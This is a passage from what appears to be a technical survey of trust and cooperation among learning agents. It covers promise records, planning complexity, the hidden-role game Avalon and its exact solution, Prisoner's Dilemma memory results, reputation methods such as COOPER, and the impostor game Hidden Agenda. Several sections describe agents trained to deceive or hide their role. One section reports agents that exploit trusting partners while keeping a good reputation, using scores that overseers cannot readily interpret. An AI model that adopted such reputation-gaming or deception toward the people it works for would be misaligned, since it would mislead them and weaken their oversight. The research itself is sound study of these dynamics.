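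To enforce commitments, the environment must store one of k promises, or none, for every ordered pair of robots. A's promise to B is separate from B's promise to A, so n robots form n(n − 1) pairs, and storing their promises multiplies the number of states by (k + 1)ⁿ⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾. With six possible promises, this factor is 7² = 49 for two robots, 7⁶ = 117,649 for three, and 7²⁰, or about 8 × 10¹⁶, for five.

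| Number of states | Two robots | Three robots | Five robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions and loads | 2,400 | 110,400 | 2.0 × 10⁸ |
| With hidden roles | 9,600 | 883,200 | 6.5 × 10⁹ |
| With hidden roles and a record of promises | 470,400 | 1.0 × 10¹¹ | 5.2 × 10²⁶ |

The last row applies only if the environment uses the promises, for example by enforcing or displaying them. If breaking a promise has no consequences under the rules, the environment doesn't need to store it, and the players have to remember it themselves. Designers can also store less. In the five-robot warehouse, one bit per ordered pair of robots, showing whether A has ever broken a promise to B, multiplies the number of states by about a million, while one public bit per robot multiplies it by 32.

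### Promises that depend on the other side's action

The promise that solved the Prisoner's Dilemma was conditional: "I will cooperate if and only if you do." If each player has m actions, a rule of the form "my action given yours" assigns one of my m actions to each of yours, so there are mᵐ such rules. With two actions there are four, namely always cooperate, always defect, copy the other player, and do the opposite. With the robots' five moves there are 3,125, and with ten actions there are 10¹⁰.

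If the record for two robots can hold any of the 3,125 rules or none, it multiplies the number of states by 3,126², or about 9.8 million, instead of by 49. If a robot's rule can depend on the moves of four partners, the rule must specify a reply to each of 5⁴ = 625 combinations of moves, so there are 5⁶²⁵, or about 10⁴³⁷, possible rules. The trained agents of Zhu and colleagues and of Christoffersen and colleagues chose from far fewer options.

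### Storage and rare situations

The simplest reinforcement learning methods store a value for every action in every state. For five robots in the plain warehouse, this takes about a billion values, or 4 gigabytes at four bytes each, which fits on a laptop. Adding hidden roles and a record of promises increases this to about 10²⁸ bytes, or ten thousand trillion terabytes.

Even with unlimited storage, an agent would meet most of these states too rarely to learn from them. Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2022) trained agents for a billion steps per run in *Hidden Agenda*, a grid game in which one of five agents secretly works against the rest. A billion steps spread evenly over the states of the full two-robot warehouse would visit each one about 2,100 times. In the three-robot version, they would reach at most 1% of the states, and in the five-robot version about one in 5 × 10¹⁷.

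In practice, agents visit states very unevenly, because agents that begin with random moves seldom cooperate by chance. Suppose two robots gain only if each makes one particular promise and then keeps it by making the right move for three steps in a row. Random play achieves this about once in 7² × 5⁶ = 765,625 attempts. If the reward arrives even later, the robots also have to learn that the promises led to it.

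These computing demands give designers a reason to keep environments simple, but little written evidence shows that they did so for this reason. Amo writes that agents often communicate through very simple signals because of "computational limitations", but he mentions this only in passing and gives no figures. He capped the number of ghosts in his own tower game because the learning software needs each agent's observation to have a fixed length, which would be true even in a small state space. Kopparapu and colleagues tested each setting of their game with only one random seed "due to resource constraints", which limited their search for a balanced game but not the game's design. They also argue that earlier turn-based games, with few actions and observations, limited how complex cooperation and deception could become.

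### Why planning for several agents is hard

The known limits on planning apply beyond any single learning method. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, which first appeared in 2000, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) studied a planner who knows all the rules of a game and writes every agent's policy in advance. The agents share one reward, and the planner must determine whether any set of policies reaches a given total reward within a given number of steps.

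A problem is easy in the theoretical sense if a computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of computing steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the problem's description. The classes in the table run from easiest to hardest, and "complete" means that a problem is among the hardest in its class. The results assume that the game has fewer steps than states.

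| Who acts | Class | Time needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| One agent that sees the full state | P-complete | Polynomial |
| One agent that sees part of the state | PSPACE-complete | Probably more than polynomial; known exact methods take exponential time |
| Two or more agents that each see a different part | NEXP-complete | Certainly more than polynomial, and probably doubly exponential |

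The number of possible policies can grow doubly exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose that at every step a robot sees whether an aisle is free or blocked, and then either goes or waits. Its policy must name an action for every sequence of observations it might have made. Over three steps there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 sequences and 2¹⁴ = 16,384 policies. Over five steps there are 62 sequences and about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ policies. The number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of sequences.

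A single agent can replace its history with a belief, which lists the probability of each state it might be in. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) points out that such a summary is not generally available when several agents act. An agent's best move also depends on what its partner has seen, because that determines what the partner will do.

The proof by Bernstein and colleagues uses a tiling puzzle. Each of two agents sees one random position on a large square board and names a tile for it, without knowing the other's position. The environment penalizes them if the two tiles could not belong to the same valid pattern, for example because they name different tiles for the same position. The agents can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if they agree beforehand on a valid pattern for the whole board. On a board of 1,024 by 1,024, the environment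 needs 40 random bits to pick the positions and does not store them in full, so it has relatively few states. But the agents need a plan for more than a million squares, so a game with a small state space can still be hard.

A planner also can't get around the problem by treating the agents as one. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), exact translations into a single-agent problem exist, but they are exponentially larger.

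Some structures make planning much easier. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) covers agents that cannot affect one another's movements or observations and that together see the full state, such as two robots in separate aisles connected only by a shared bonus. Planning for these agents is NP-complete, so a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. If the agents also have a single common goal state and every action costs the same, the problem becomes P-complete.

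Messages remove this independence, because what one robot hears depends on what another does. They can still make planning easier for a team, since teammates who could share all their observations without penalty could act as a single agent. Rivals cannot do this, because their reports may be false.

Conflicting interests can also make a game hard to solve, even when nothing is secret and each player moves only once. Finding a Nash equilibrium is easy for two players with directly opposed interests but, as *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) recounts, PPAD-complete for two players whose interests may partly agree. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for PPAD-complete problems. The paper proves that finding an equilibrium is also PPAD-complete for two opposing teams of at least two players each.

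### An exact solution for Avalon

All these results concern the worst case, and a particular game can be much easier. The board game *The Resistance: Avalon* is a good test because it combines hidden roles with an enormous number of possible histories. In the five-player version, three players belong to the Resistance and two are spies, who know each other's roles. In each of up to five rounds, players propose a team of two or three for a mission and vote on it. A spy on the team can secretly make the mission fail. The Resistance needs three successful missions to win, and the spies need three failures. One Resistance player, Merlin, knows who the spies are, but the spies can still win at the end by correctly guessing who Merlin is.

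*Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) puts the number of information sets at 10⁵⁶ or more. An information set is a group of situations that a player choosing an action cannot tell apart. The paper's count covers only the longest possible game, which has 25 proposals, each with 10 possible teams and 16 ways for the vote to produce the required result. This gives 160²⁵, or about 1.3 × 10⁵⁵, which is below the paper's figure, but the count leaves out shorter games and all private information, so the true number is larger. Almost all of this size comes from the public proposals and votes, since there are only 60 ways to assign the roles.

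Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden-Role Games*, nevertheless computed exact equilibria for several five- and six-player versions. Their method has four steps.

1. They look for the majority's best joint strategy against a minority that knows this strategy and responds as well as it can.
2. They add an imaginary mediator who is always on the majority's side. They prove that the majority loses nothing if honest players privately tell the mediator everything they know and then follow its recommendations. This makes it unnecessary to search through all possible conversations. Spies may lie to the mediator, but only in ways that an honest player's report could have sounded.
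3. They treat the spies as one player. This leaves a game between the mediator and a single adversary with opposite interests, which a computer can solve in time polynomial in the size of the game.
4. They replace the mediator with secure multi-party computation, a set of cryptographic protocols that lets the players work out the recommendations together without revealing their secrets. This works if more than half of the players are honest.

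In Avalon, the mediator can dictate who goes on each mission, so the calculation can leave out the proposals and votes, which account for nearly all of the 10⁵⁶ information sets. Carminati and colleagues also prove that, in the five-player game, the two smallest missions can count as automatic successes. The Resistance then needs to succeed in only one of the other three missions, each of which has three players. These simplifications reduce the simplest version of the game to about 5,900 possible endings.

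Without Merlin, the game's solution can be worked out by hand. There are ten possible trios of honest players, and the mediator can try three of them, so the Resistance wins with probability 3/10. With Merlin, the probability rises to 2/3. Merlin tells the mediator who the spies are. Each spy can send a false report, but the mediator can try all three reports in three missions. The Resistance therefore always completes its missions, and the spies must guess which of the three honest players is Merlin.

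Both values match those that the computer scientist Paul Christiano derived by hand in 2018, which is good evidence that the method is correct. Versions with more special roles need substantial computation. In one, the spy Mordred is hidden from Merlin, and the Resistance wins the five-player game with probability 731/1782, about 41%. On a machine with 64 processors, an approximate solution to the largest game took under ten minutes, while exact solutions took hours or tens of hours.

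### What the solution depends on

The Avalon result shows that a game with 10⁵⁶ information sets can be tractable, but the result depends on features that many mixed-motive games lack.

Most importantly, the players form two teams with directly opposed interests, so any two players either share all their interests or none, and honest players never gain by cheating one another. The game therefore tests whether players can work out whom to trust and how to handle lies, but honest players need no commitments among themselves. By contrast, if every robot in the warehouse worked for a different firm, a mediator would have no honest majority with a common goal to serve.

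The method also relies on private communication. With only public communication, computing the value of such games is NP-hard in general, even when a single player controls the whole minority. Carminati and colleagues leave open whether any finite procedure can always compute it. If the members of the minority cannot coordinate perfectly, the problem is hard even with private communication. Imperfect coordination doesn't matter in Avalon with up to six players, because the spies know each other's roles and have nothing to coordinate once the mediator dictates the missions. With seven players, some versions hide one spy from the others. One six-player version with four special roles was too large to solve.

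Private communication also changes what players can achieve. In another of the paper's examples, five players each choose heads or tails, and one of them is a secret adversary. The other four win only if all five choices match. They win at most 1/16 of the time with public messages or no messages, but can win 1/6 of the time with private ones. A designer who adds private channels to make a game solvable is therefore no longer solving the original game.

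Finally, the solution assumes that the honest players have agreed on a strategy in advance. It does not specify how an agent should play with strangers who follow other strategies.

### Learning without listing states

A neural network takes a description of the state as a list of numbers and calculates a value or an action from it. It uses the same adjustable weights for every state, so it doesn't need a separate entry for each one, and what it learns in one state carries over to similar ones. The record of promises among five robots could be filled in about 8 × 10¹⁶ ways, but 20 × 7 = 140 inputs can describe it, one for each of the 7 possible entries in each of the 20 places. Adding a sixth robot would multiply the number of ways by 7¹⁰, or about 280 million, but would add only 70 inputs.

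DeepRole, the Avalon program of Serrino and colleagues, shows how far a game's state space can be reduced. It divides the game into 45 parts, according to the number of successes, failures and proposals so far, and uses a small network trained for each part. Each network's inputs are the current proposer and the probabilities of the 60 role assignments. DeepRole updates these probabilities from the players' actions and sets the probability of any logically impossible assignment to zero. Judging by the layer sizes, each network has about 17,000 weights, or about 750,000 in all.

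Training took roughly 48 hours on 480 processor cores. DeepRole then joined games on a website where people play Avalon. In groups with four humans, it won 60.0% of 80 games, while humans in the same position won 48.1%. The difference is only about twice the standard error, but DeepRole also did better than humans in much larger samples of games where the other four players were copies of DeepRole. It didn't read or write any chat messages, although the humans could talk freely.

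The worst-case results apply to neural networks too, so a network may find a good policy for a particular game but cannot do so efficiently for every game. DeepRole's planning method is guaranteed to approach an equilibrium only in two-player zero-sum games, so the guarantee does not cover five-player Avalon. Training can also produce different behaviour from run to run. Kopparapu and colleagues repeated the same training ten times with different random seeds, and the agents ended up in three distinct patterns of play.

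Sharing weights between similar states can cause mistakes when a small difference matters. For example, a partner's promise to leave an aisle free changes only 2 of the 140 inputs, but may require the opposite move. The network learns to distinguish the state with the promise from the one without it only if training includes enough cases where the promise mattered, so rare situations remain a problem.

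Language models start with an advantage. They read a description of the situation in words, and they learned from text full of promises, threats and lies, so they don't have to discover what a promise is through random play. But familiarity with human conversation may not lead to the best play. Carminati and colleagues expect optimal strategies in hidden-role games to use messages that look nothing like natural language, such as the steps of a cryptographic protocol. A language model must also process a longer text after every round to account for everything the players have said and done.

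## Memory: what an agent must remember about others

In the warehouse, a robot can react to a promise directly if the environment stores and displays it. Otherwise the robot sees the promise only when it arrives. Suppose a robot promises to keep the middle aisle free and drives into it eight steps later. A partner that reacts only to its present view sees just a robot in an aisle. The partner must remember the promise to recognise that it was broken, and remember the breach to be more careful next time. The robot that made the promise must also remember it to keep it reliably.

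The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is the extreme case, because a player's current observation is the same in every round. According to *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces*, players who remember nothing can use only unconditional strategies, such as cooperating with a fixed probability.

The earlier game, against a partner who plays grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always defects, shows why memory matters. At a continuation probability of 0.9, the threshold for opening with cooperation was p = 1/18, because the player could stop cooperating after losing a single point to a defector. A player without memory can't react to the partner's defection. If it always cooperates, it scores 20 against grim trigger and −10 against the defector, while always defecting scores 3 and 0. Cooperating is therefore at least as good only if 20p − 10(1 − p) ≥ 3p,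 which requires p to be at least 10/27, and randomising does no better. Remembering one round lowers the required probability from 37% to under 6%.

### How many strategies there are

A memory-n strategy depends only on the last n rounds. With two players and two actions, a round has four possible outcomes. A deterministic memory-one strategy specifies an action for each outcome, so there are 2⁴ = 16 such strategies, ignoring the opening move. Tit-for-tat is one of them. Each further round of memory multiplies the number of histories by four, and the number of strategies grows much faster.

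| Rounds remembered | Possible histories | Deterministic strategies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 3 | 64 | 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |

*Evolutionary games on graphs* gives a general formula for the number of possible strategies. With N players, Q actions and a memory of M rounds, there are Q^(NM) histories and Q to the power of Q^(NM) strategies. Five players with two actions each have 2⁵ = 32 possible outcomes per round, so even a memory of one round allows 2³², or about 4.3 billion, strategies. Two warehouse robots with five moves each have about 3 × 10¹⁷ memory-one strategies. If the robots can also send messages, each has 35 actions, and the number rises to about 10¹⁸⁹¹.

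These figures count the strategies a learner has to choose among, not how much it has to store. A history of three rounds between two players fits into six bits. It is harder to learn which histories require a different response.

Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, made this search manageable by studying strategies that look only at the other player's last n moves. They asked which of these never defect first and leave the other player no reason to defect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other 3. A strategy with a memory of one move qualifies if it always cooperates after cooperation and cooperates at most two-thirds of the time after defection. With a memory of two moves, the limit is two-thirds after two defections and five-sixths after one defection and one cooperation, averaged over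 the two possible orders.

Tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, breaks the last condition. An opponent who alternates between cooperation and defection never triggers retaliation and averages 2.5, from alternating payoffs of 2 and 3, instead of the 2 it would earn by always cooperating.

For longer memories, Glynatsi and colleagues solved the case of players who count only the other's defections in the last n rounds. With these payoffs, each defection must lower the probability of cooperation by at least 1/(3n). Counting simplifies the strategy but doesn't save memory, because the player must remember the exact sequence of moves to drop the oldest from the count each round.

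### When one round of memory is enough

Press and Dyson (2012) proved in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that a player gains nothing by remembering more than its opponent does. If one player looks only at the last round, the other can replace any strategy, however long its memory, with one that also looks only at the last round, and each player's score will stay the same.

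To find that strategy, Column averages over whatever Row has forgotten. Suppose that after a round of mutual cooperation, Column cooperates with probability 0.9 if the round before was also mutual cooperation, and 0.3 if it was not. If two-thirds of the rounds of mutual cooperation follow another such round, the average is 0.9 × ⅔ + 0.3 × ⅓ = 0.7. If Column instead cooperated with probability 0.7 after every round of mutual cooperation, and averaged in the same way for the other three outcomes, the long-run mix of outcomes would be the same. Row cannot respond to the difference because it doesn't remember the earlier round.

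Press and Dyson used this result to show how much a player with one round of memory can achieve. Under their formulas and the payoffs used here, Row can cooperate with probability 0.8 after mutual cooperation, 0.5 after being exploited, 0.3 after exploiting Column, and never after mutual defection. Row's average score is then three times Column's, whatever Column does and however much it remembers. Column does best by always cooperating, which earns Column 0.8 a round and Row 2.4.

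In *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), an online discussion of the paper, Press relayed the economist Drew Fudenberg's intuitive explanation. In a purely repeated game, nothing links one round to the next, so a player has a reason to consider the past only if the opponent does. This reasoning also indicates that the theorem holds for purely repeated games.

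- The same two players repeat the same game indefinitely, with the same moves and payoffs each time. In Pittaras's food game, by contrast, a lie makes the partner hungrier in later rounds.
- The players care about their average score over the whole game.
- Column already knows which short strategy to use. The right averages depend on how Row plays, and Press and Dyson note that Column has to play or simulate the long-memory game for long enough to calculate them.

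The last condition excludes most problems of trust, in which an agent does not yet know what kind of partner it has met. Suppose half of all partners are reciprocators, who copy the agent's last move but make the opposite move by mistake 20% of the time. The other half toss a coin each round. Against a reciprocator, always cooperating earns 1.4 a round and always defecting earns 0.6. Against a coin-tosser, the figures are 0.5 and 1.5. The agent therefore needs to know which type it faces, but it learns little from one round. If it cooperates and the partner cooperates next, the probability that the partner is a reciprocator rises only from 50% to 62%. If the agent cooperates ten times and the partner responds cooperatively eight times, the probability rises to 87%.

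Each partner here remembers at most one round, so the agent needs a longer memory only to identify its partner's type. Once it knew the type, a short-memory strategy would be enough. Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, likewise found that memory-one strategies are at a disadvantage against several opponents, and that optimised strategies with longer memories can outperform them. Glynatsi and colleagues add that, in experiments with people, longer memory seems to matter most when players sometimes defect by mistake.

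Extortion also works less well in a population. In the online discussion, the game theorists Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak pointed out that successful strategies spread, so extortioners increasingly meet one another and both get nothing. *The Art of War* reports that such strategies are generally unstable in evolving populations but can be effective if players recognise their opponents' type. To do that, a player needs information about others that the last round may not contain.

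### When simple beliefs undermine cooperation

Remembering the last round helps only if an agent also learns what follows from it. Spiegler (2025), in *Machine-Learning to Trust*, studied agents who remember one period but are penalized for complicated beliefs. In his mathematical model, players form an endless line, and each plays a Prisoner's Dilemma with the next. A player gains 1 if the next player cooperates and loses θ by cooperating. Before choosing, it sees only θ and the previous player's move.

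A player is willing to cooperate if doing so raises the next player's probability of cooperating by at least θ. With θ = 0.6, full cooperation is an equilibrium if each player always cooperates when the previous player cooperated and would cooperate with probability 0.4 if the previous player had defected. Cooperating then raises the next player's probability of cooperating by exactly 0.6, so players are indifferent between the two moves and have no reason to defect.

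Spiegler then gives the players a statistical habit common in machine learning: they prefer a simpler prediction unless a more complex one is sufficiently more accurate. A player can predict the next player's behaviour separately after cooperation and after defection, or use one average for both. Each separate prediction adds a penalty of c. A player who uses the average believes its own move does not affect the next player's behaviour, and therefore defects.

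If a share q of players cooperate, keeping the predictions separate lowers the mean squared error by q(1 − q)θ². Cooperation survives only if this reduction is at least c. Since q(1 − q) is at most 1/4, cooperation is impossible if c exceeds θ²/4, which is 0.09 here.

| Cost of each prediction (c), with θ = 0.6 | Highest possible cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.05 | 83% |
| 0.08 | 67% |
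| 0.09 | 50% |
| Above 0.09 | 0% |

Cooperation depends on what would happen after a defection. But as people cooperate more, defections become rarer, and predicting what follows them separately improves accuracy less. An algorithm that optimizes for both accuracy and simplicity will eventually stop distinguishing between what follows cooperation and what follows defection. This can happen sooner when cooperating requires a smaller sacrifice. With θ = 0.4, the two predictions differ less, so separating them adds less accuracy, and cooperation already fails when c exceeds 0.04.

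More varied environments also make cooperation harder. Suppose θ can take many values, and players must learn how others respond at each of them. Spiegler proves that, in a stricter version of the equilibrium, for almost any set of values, cooperation is possible at m of them only if 2cm³ is at most 1. With c = 0.01, cooperation is possible at no more than three values. If there are 100 equally likely values, the overall cooperation rate is at most 3%.

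This is consistent with Press and Dyson's theorem. The theorem concerns how far back players look, while Spiegler fixes that at one period and penalizes the distinctions players draw within it. Giving agents a long memory therefore does not ensure that they will learn to use it.

The model is still very different from any trained system. Cooperation requires players to be exactly indifferent, which Spiegler acknowledges would almost never happen if they learned from limited data. His players have unlimited data, even though limited data is the usual reason for penalizing complexity. His analysis covers algorithms that predict others' behaviour and then respond to the prediction, not reinforcement learning that links actions directly to rewards.

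### Betrayals that pay now and cost later

With a continuation probability of 0.9, a single defection against grim trigger gains 1 point immediately and then loses 2 points in every later round, for an average total loss of 18. The incentive to cooperate is clear to anyone who knows the partner's strategy, but an agent that learns directly from rewards has to discover it from a stream of actions and rewards.

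A delay in noticing defection weakens both the incentive to cooperate and the evidence that cooperation is better. If the partner notices the defections only after k rounds, the player earns 3 a round instead of 2 until then, and 0 instead of 2 afterwards. Cooperation is the better plan if 3δᵏ ≥ 1, where δ is the continuation probability. At δ = 0.9, this holds for delays of up to ten rounds. With a ten-round delay, cooperation still earns more in the long run, but a learner that defects is rewarded ten times in a row before its payoff falls.

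The agent then has to work out that its choice in round 1 led to the loss in round 11. This is the credit assignment problem that Amo suspected in his tower game, but it is harder here because the choice affected the outcome through another agent's decision.

Memory is part of the solution because a learner whose input contains no trace of the betrayal cannot tell the rounds before it from the rounds after. The learner then averages the values of dealing with a trusting partner and an angry one, and cannot adapt to either.

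A recurrent neural network, such as the one the agents in *Hidden Agenda* use, passes a list of numbers from each step to the next and updates it with each new observation. Training determines what the list retains. The list has a fixed length, so new information may displace old. Learning that an old observation matters requires tracing its effect back through every step in between, which takes more computation and storage as the interval grows.

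Language models usually carry history in the context window, the text a model can take into account at once. This preserves exact wording, which is useful for checking promises, but every round adds tokens, the units of text that models process and providers usually charge for. Experimenters therefore often shorten the record. A three-round record, as in *CoopEval*, omits a betrayal from four rounds back. Ratings, such as the trust scores in *When Agents Lie*, are shorter still.

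### Reducing history to a reputation

A rating can sometimes replace a history without loss. To tell a reciprocator from a coin-tosser in the earlier example, an agent that keeps cooperating needs only the number of rounds and the number of cooperative replies. The order of the replies does not matter because neither type changes. Reputation systems rely on a similar simplification and also let agents learn from encounters they did not take part in.

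In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021), each agent's reputation is a single bit, good or bad. An agent sees its own reputation and its partner's, then chooses whether to cooperate. These two reputations can combine in four ways, so there are 16 possible rules for choosing. A social norm assigns the agent's new reputation based on what it did and whether its partner was good or bad, so there are also 16 possible norms. Together they make 256 combinations of rule and norm, far fewer than the 65,536 strategies with a memory of two rounds.

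A norm called stern judging gives a good reputation to agents that cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones. Under simpler norms, an agent that refuses to help a cheat looks like a cheat itself. Stern judging avoids this problem and, in theory, can make cooperation stable.

Anastassacos and colleagues imposed this norm on ten Q-learning agents, which store a value for each action in each situation. The agents met at random for 10,000 episodes of 200 encounters. Even when cooperating gave the partner ten times what the cooperator gave up, they cooperated only about 40% of the time. When it gave the partner five times as much, stern judging worked little better than a useless norm, although models in which agents copy successful neighbours predict about 70% cooperation.

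The proposed explanation is that universal defection remains an equilibrium, and reputations mean nothing until enough agents act on them. The researchers stabilised cooperation by both adding agents with fixed, cooperative rules and giving learners an extra reward based on how well their strategy would do against itself. This worked even when agents also had to learn how to assign reputations. But the extra reward makes the result weaker evidence that self-interested agents can learn to use reputation on their own.

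A one-bit reputation also discards much of an agent's history. Under these norms, an agent's new reputation depends on its latest action and its partner's standing, not on its own earlier reputation, so an agent that has cheated 99 times becomes good by cooperating once with a good partner.

### Why reputations are hard to learn from

Reputation makes credit assignment harder because an action's consequences pass through third parties. If A cheats B, B may give A a bad rating, C may see it and refuse to help A, and D may then judge C for refusing. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) calls this the influence attribution problem. Its learner observes the other agents' public behaviour and builds models of how they act and rate one another. It then calculates how a small change in its own actions or ratings would affect its later rewards through the other agents' responses.

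In a donation game, where one agent gives up some payoff so that another gains more, this method reached 99% of the reference value for full cooperation. When the task required treating partners differently, four standard or reputation-based methods learned to treat every partner the same. The experiment tested only whether a single learner could adapt to an established population with fixed rules, so it remains open whether a group of such learners could establish a reputation system together.

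In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2025), agents learn how to rate their neighbours. The method, LR2, updates each reputation as a running average of the old reputation and the latest ratings. This needs only one stored number, unlike a count over the last n rounds. If the old reputation has a weight of 0.9, ratings from ten rounds ago still count about a third as much as the latest. But a partner that is always mediocre can end up with much the same average as one that alternates between generosity and betrayal.

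LR2 also multiplies part of each agent's reward by its reputation, so a good reputation is valuable by design. *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) criticises this because it magnifies losses too. If half the reward is scaled, an agent with a perfect reputation takes the full loss when a partner exploits it, while an agent with a reputation of zero takes only half. The method can therefore discourage reputable agents from cooperating.

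### COOPER: learning what a reputation means

Song and colleagues' own method, COOPER, leaves the rewards unchanged. Each agent keeps a private score between −1 and 1 for every other agent, starting at 0. In each round, an agent adjusts its scores using its neighbours' opinions, chooses an action, and then updates its partner's score based on their last two interactions. The agents learn how to assign scores and act on them from the game's rewards, although training also pushes their opinions slightly towards those of their neighbours.

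The experiments used networks of ten agents, and the method did well in several populations with fixed rules. One COOPER agent joined a group that defected by default but cooperated with anyone whose reputation was high enough. It earned a good reputation by cooperating and gave good ratings to agents that cooperated in return, and cooperation spread among the others. In a mixed group, it exploited agents who always cooperated by cooperating slightly less with them, without ruining its reputation. The method therefore teaches agents to manage their reputations, which doesn't necessarily make them trustworthy.

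When all ten agents used COOPER, they cooperated more than agents trained with LR2 or ordinary PPO. The comparison with LR2 used a milder dilemma, with a cost of 0.1 instead of 0.3 for a benefit of 0.5, because LR2 struggled with harder ones. In a grid game where agents collect coins and can hurt each other by taking the wrong colour, the improvement was moderate. Song and colleagues suggest that agents may need more history in this game.

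Removing gossip from the method reduced cooperation considerably. Cooperation never emerged without direct experience, because the agents were passing on opinions that weren't based on how anyone had behaved.

Under the rules that emerged in fully connected networks, agents tended to defect against partners with whom they had just cooperated, and to cooperate after mutual defection. Under the standard theoretical norms, agents generally do the reverse. Agents also interpreted scores differently, so one might treat 0.7 as favourable and another might not. A group can evidently cooperate using scores that do not measure trustworthiness in any ordinary sense, but a newcomer or a human supervisor would have to study how each agent used the scores before being able to interpret them.

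### When the environment computes trust

In the studies above, agents judge conduct themselves or a social norm determines how it is judged. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) builds the judgement into the environment. It has 20 environments in which agents both cooperate and compete, five of which focus on trust. At each step, an agent chooses how much to contribute. The environment tracks one agent's trust in another as a number T between 0 and 1, which affects later payoffs.

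If the other agent contributes more than a baseline, T rises by up to 10% of its distance from 1. If it contributes less, T falls by up to 30% of its current value. Pant and Yu chose this three-to-one ratio to reflect research on human relationships. The actual ratio of loss to gain depends on T, because the 30% applies to T and the 10% applies to its distance from 1. The table assumes that each move has nearly the maximum effect.

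| Trust before a defection | Trust after it | Cooperative steps needed to recover |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 0.63 | 13 |

This design attaches a precise, adjustable penalty to betrayal. Researchers can change the rates and see how learners respond, which they could not do if trust existed only inside a neural network. Pant and Yu trained 16 algorithms on the platform. In the trust and reciprocity environments, agents trained independently did as well as or better than those whose training drew on all agents' observations. In the other environments, training on shared observations gave its usual advantage.

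The formula also defines good conduct relative to an agent's own past. In the five reciprocity environments, the signal compares an agent's contribution with its own average over the last five steps. The signal is zero for an agent that has always contributed 50, and also for one that has never contributed anything. Because the signal reflects changes in behaviour but not its level, the environment would not respond to a steady cheat as a sensible partner would.

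Such an environment tests whether an agent can maintain a trust level, T, that falls quickly and recovers slowly. An agent that learns to forgo a quick gain because taking it would lower T has solved a real credit assignment problem and learned behaviour that the formula treats as trustworthy. But the formula also sets how far the agent trusts its partner, so the agent need not remember what the partner did, distinguish a mistake from a betrayal, or estimate how likely the partner is to cheat. If the agent's observations include T, even a policy without memory can react to the past.

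The platform's 101 fixed policies, each of which contributes the same amount at every step, offer a partial check. If one of them does as well as the trained agents in an environment, success there does not require reacting to the partner. To test the agent's own judgement, a designer would have to hide T and include partners who build up a high score to exploit it later.

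## Hidden Agenda: learning whom to trust from behaviour

In social deduction games such as Avalon and Werewolf (also called Mafia), players have no visible number to show how far they can trust each other. Every player has a secret role. A minority knows who is on which side and works against the uninformed majority. The majority must figure out whom it can safely cooperate with, while the minority tries to pass as members of the majority.

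Social deduction games differ in where players get their evidence. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into three families. In elimination games such as Werewolf, players learn from accusations, votes and deaths. In institutional games such as Avalon, they learn from formal steps such as team proposals and missions. In games of asymmetry such as Spyfall, they question one another to find out who lacks the knowledge the others share.

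Hidden Agenda, which Kopparapu and colleagues based partly on the video game Among Us, also gives players a space to move around in, so they can base their suspicions on what others do as well as how they vote.

### How the game works

Four crewmates and one impostor share a spaceship, drawn as a grid of 40 by 31 squares. Only the impostor knows everyone's role. Each player sees an area of 11 by 11 squares, most of it in front of them.

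- **Fuel.** Crewmates collect fuel cells from rooms near the corners and drop them into a grate in the centre. They need 32 cells and can carry two at a time, so the task takes at least 16 trips.
- **Freezing.** The impostor has a beam that reaches two squares ahead and freezes a crewmate for the rest of the game. It must then wait before firing again.
- **Voting.** A vote starts when an active crewmate outside the beam sees it fired, or when 200 steps have passed without a vote. For 25 steps, each player names a suspect or abstains, sees how the others voted one step earlier, and may change its vote. Only the votes in the last step count. A player named by at least half of the active players goes to jail for the rest of the game.

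The crewmates win by delivering the fuel or jailing the impostor. The impostor wins when only one crewmate is still active. After 3,000 steps, the game is a draw.

Each member of the winning team gets 4 points, and each loser gets −4. Players also get smaller rewards during the game to guide learning. A crewmate earns 0.25 for picking up a cell and 0.25 for delivering it. When the impostor freezes a crewmate, the impostor gains 1 point and the crewmate loses 1. If the four crewmates divide the work equally, each picks up and delivers eight cells and earns 4 points for them, as much as for winning.

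Working beside another player requires trust, because an impostor within two squares can freeze a crewmate, but a companion may also witness an attack by someone else. Mistaken suspicion can hurt the crew too. With five active players, it takes three votes to jail someone. After one freeze, two votes out of four are enough, so the impostor needs to mislead only one crewmate. If the impostor and that crewmate jail an innocent player, one more freeze ends the game.

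Players cannot use free-form language or make explicit promises. This helps keep their choices few, with only six options for a voting player, though Kopparapu and colleagues do not say they left these out to make training feasible. Votes before the last step are a form of cheap talk that can signal suspicion or a change of mind, but a player cannot explain a vote, report where it saw someone, or promise to stay with a partner. Like the honest players in Avalon, the crewmates win or lose together, so they need no commitments among themselves.

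### Twenty training runs

Kopparapu and colleagues compared two kinds of agent. The standard kind used A3C, an actor-critic method in which one part of the network, the actor, picks actions and another, the critic, estimates the reward still to come. Actions that turn out better than the critic estimated become more likely.

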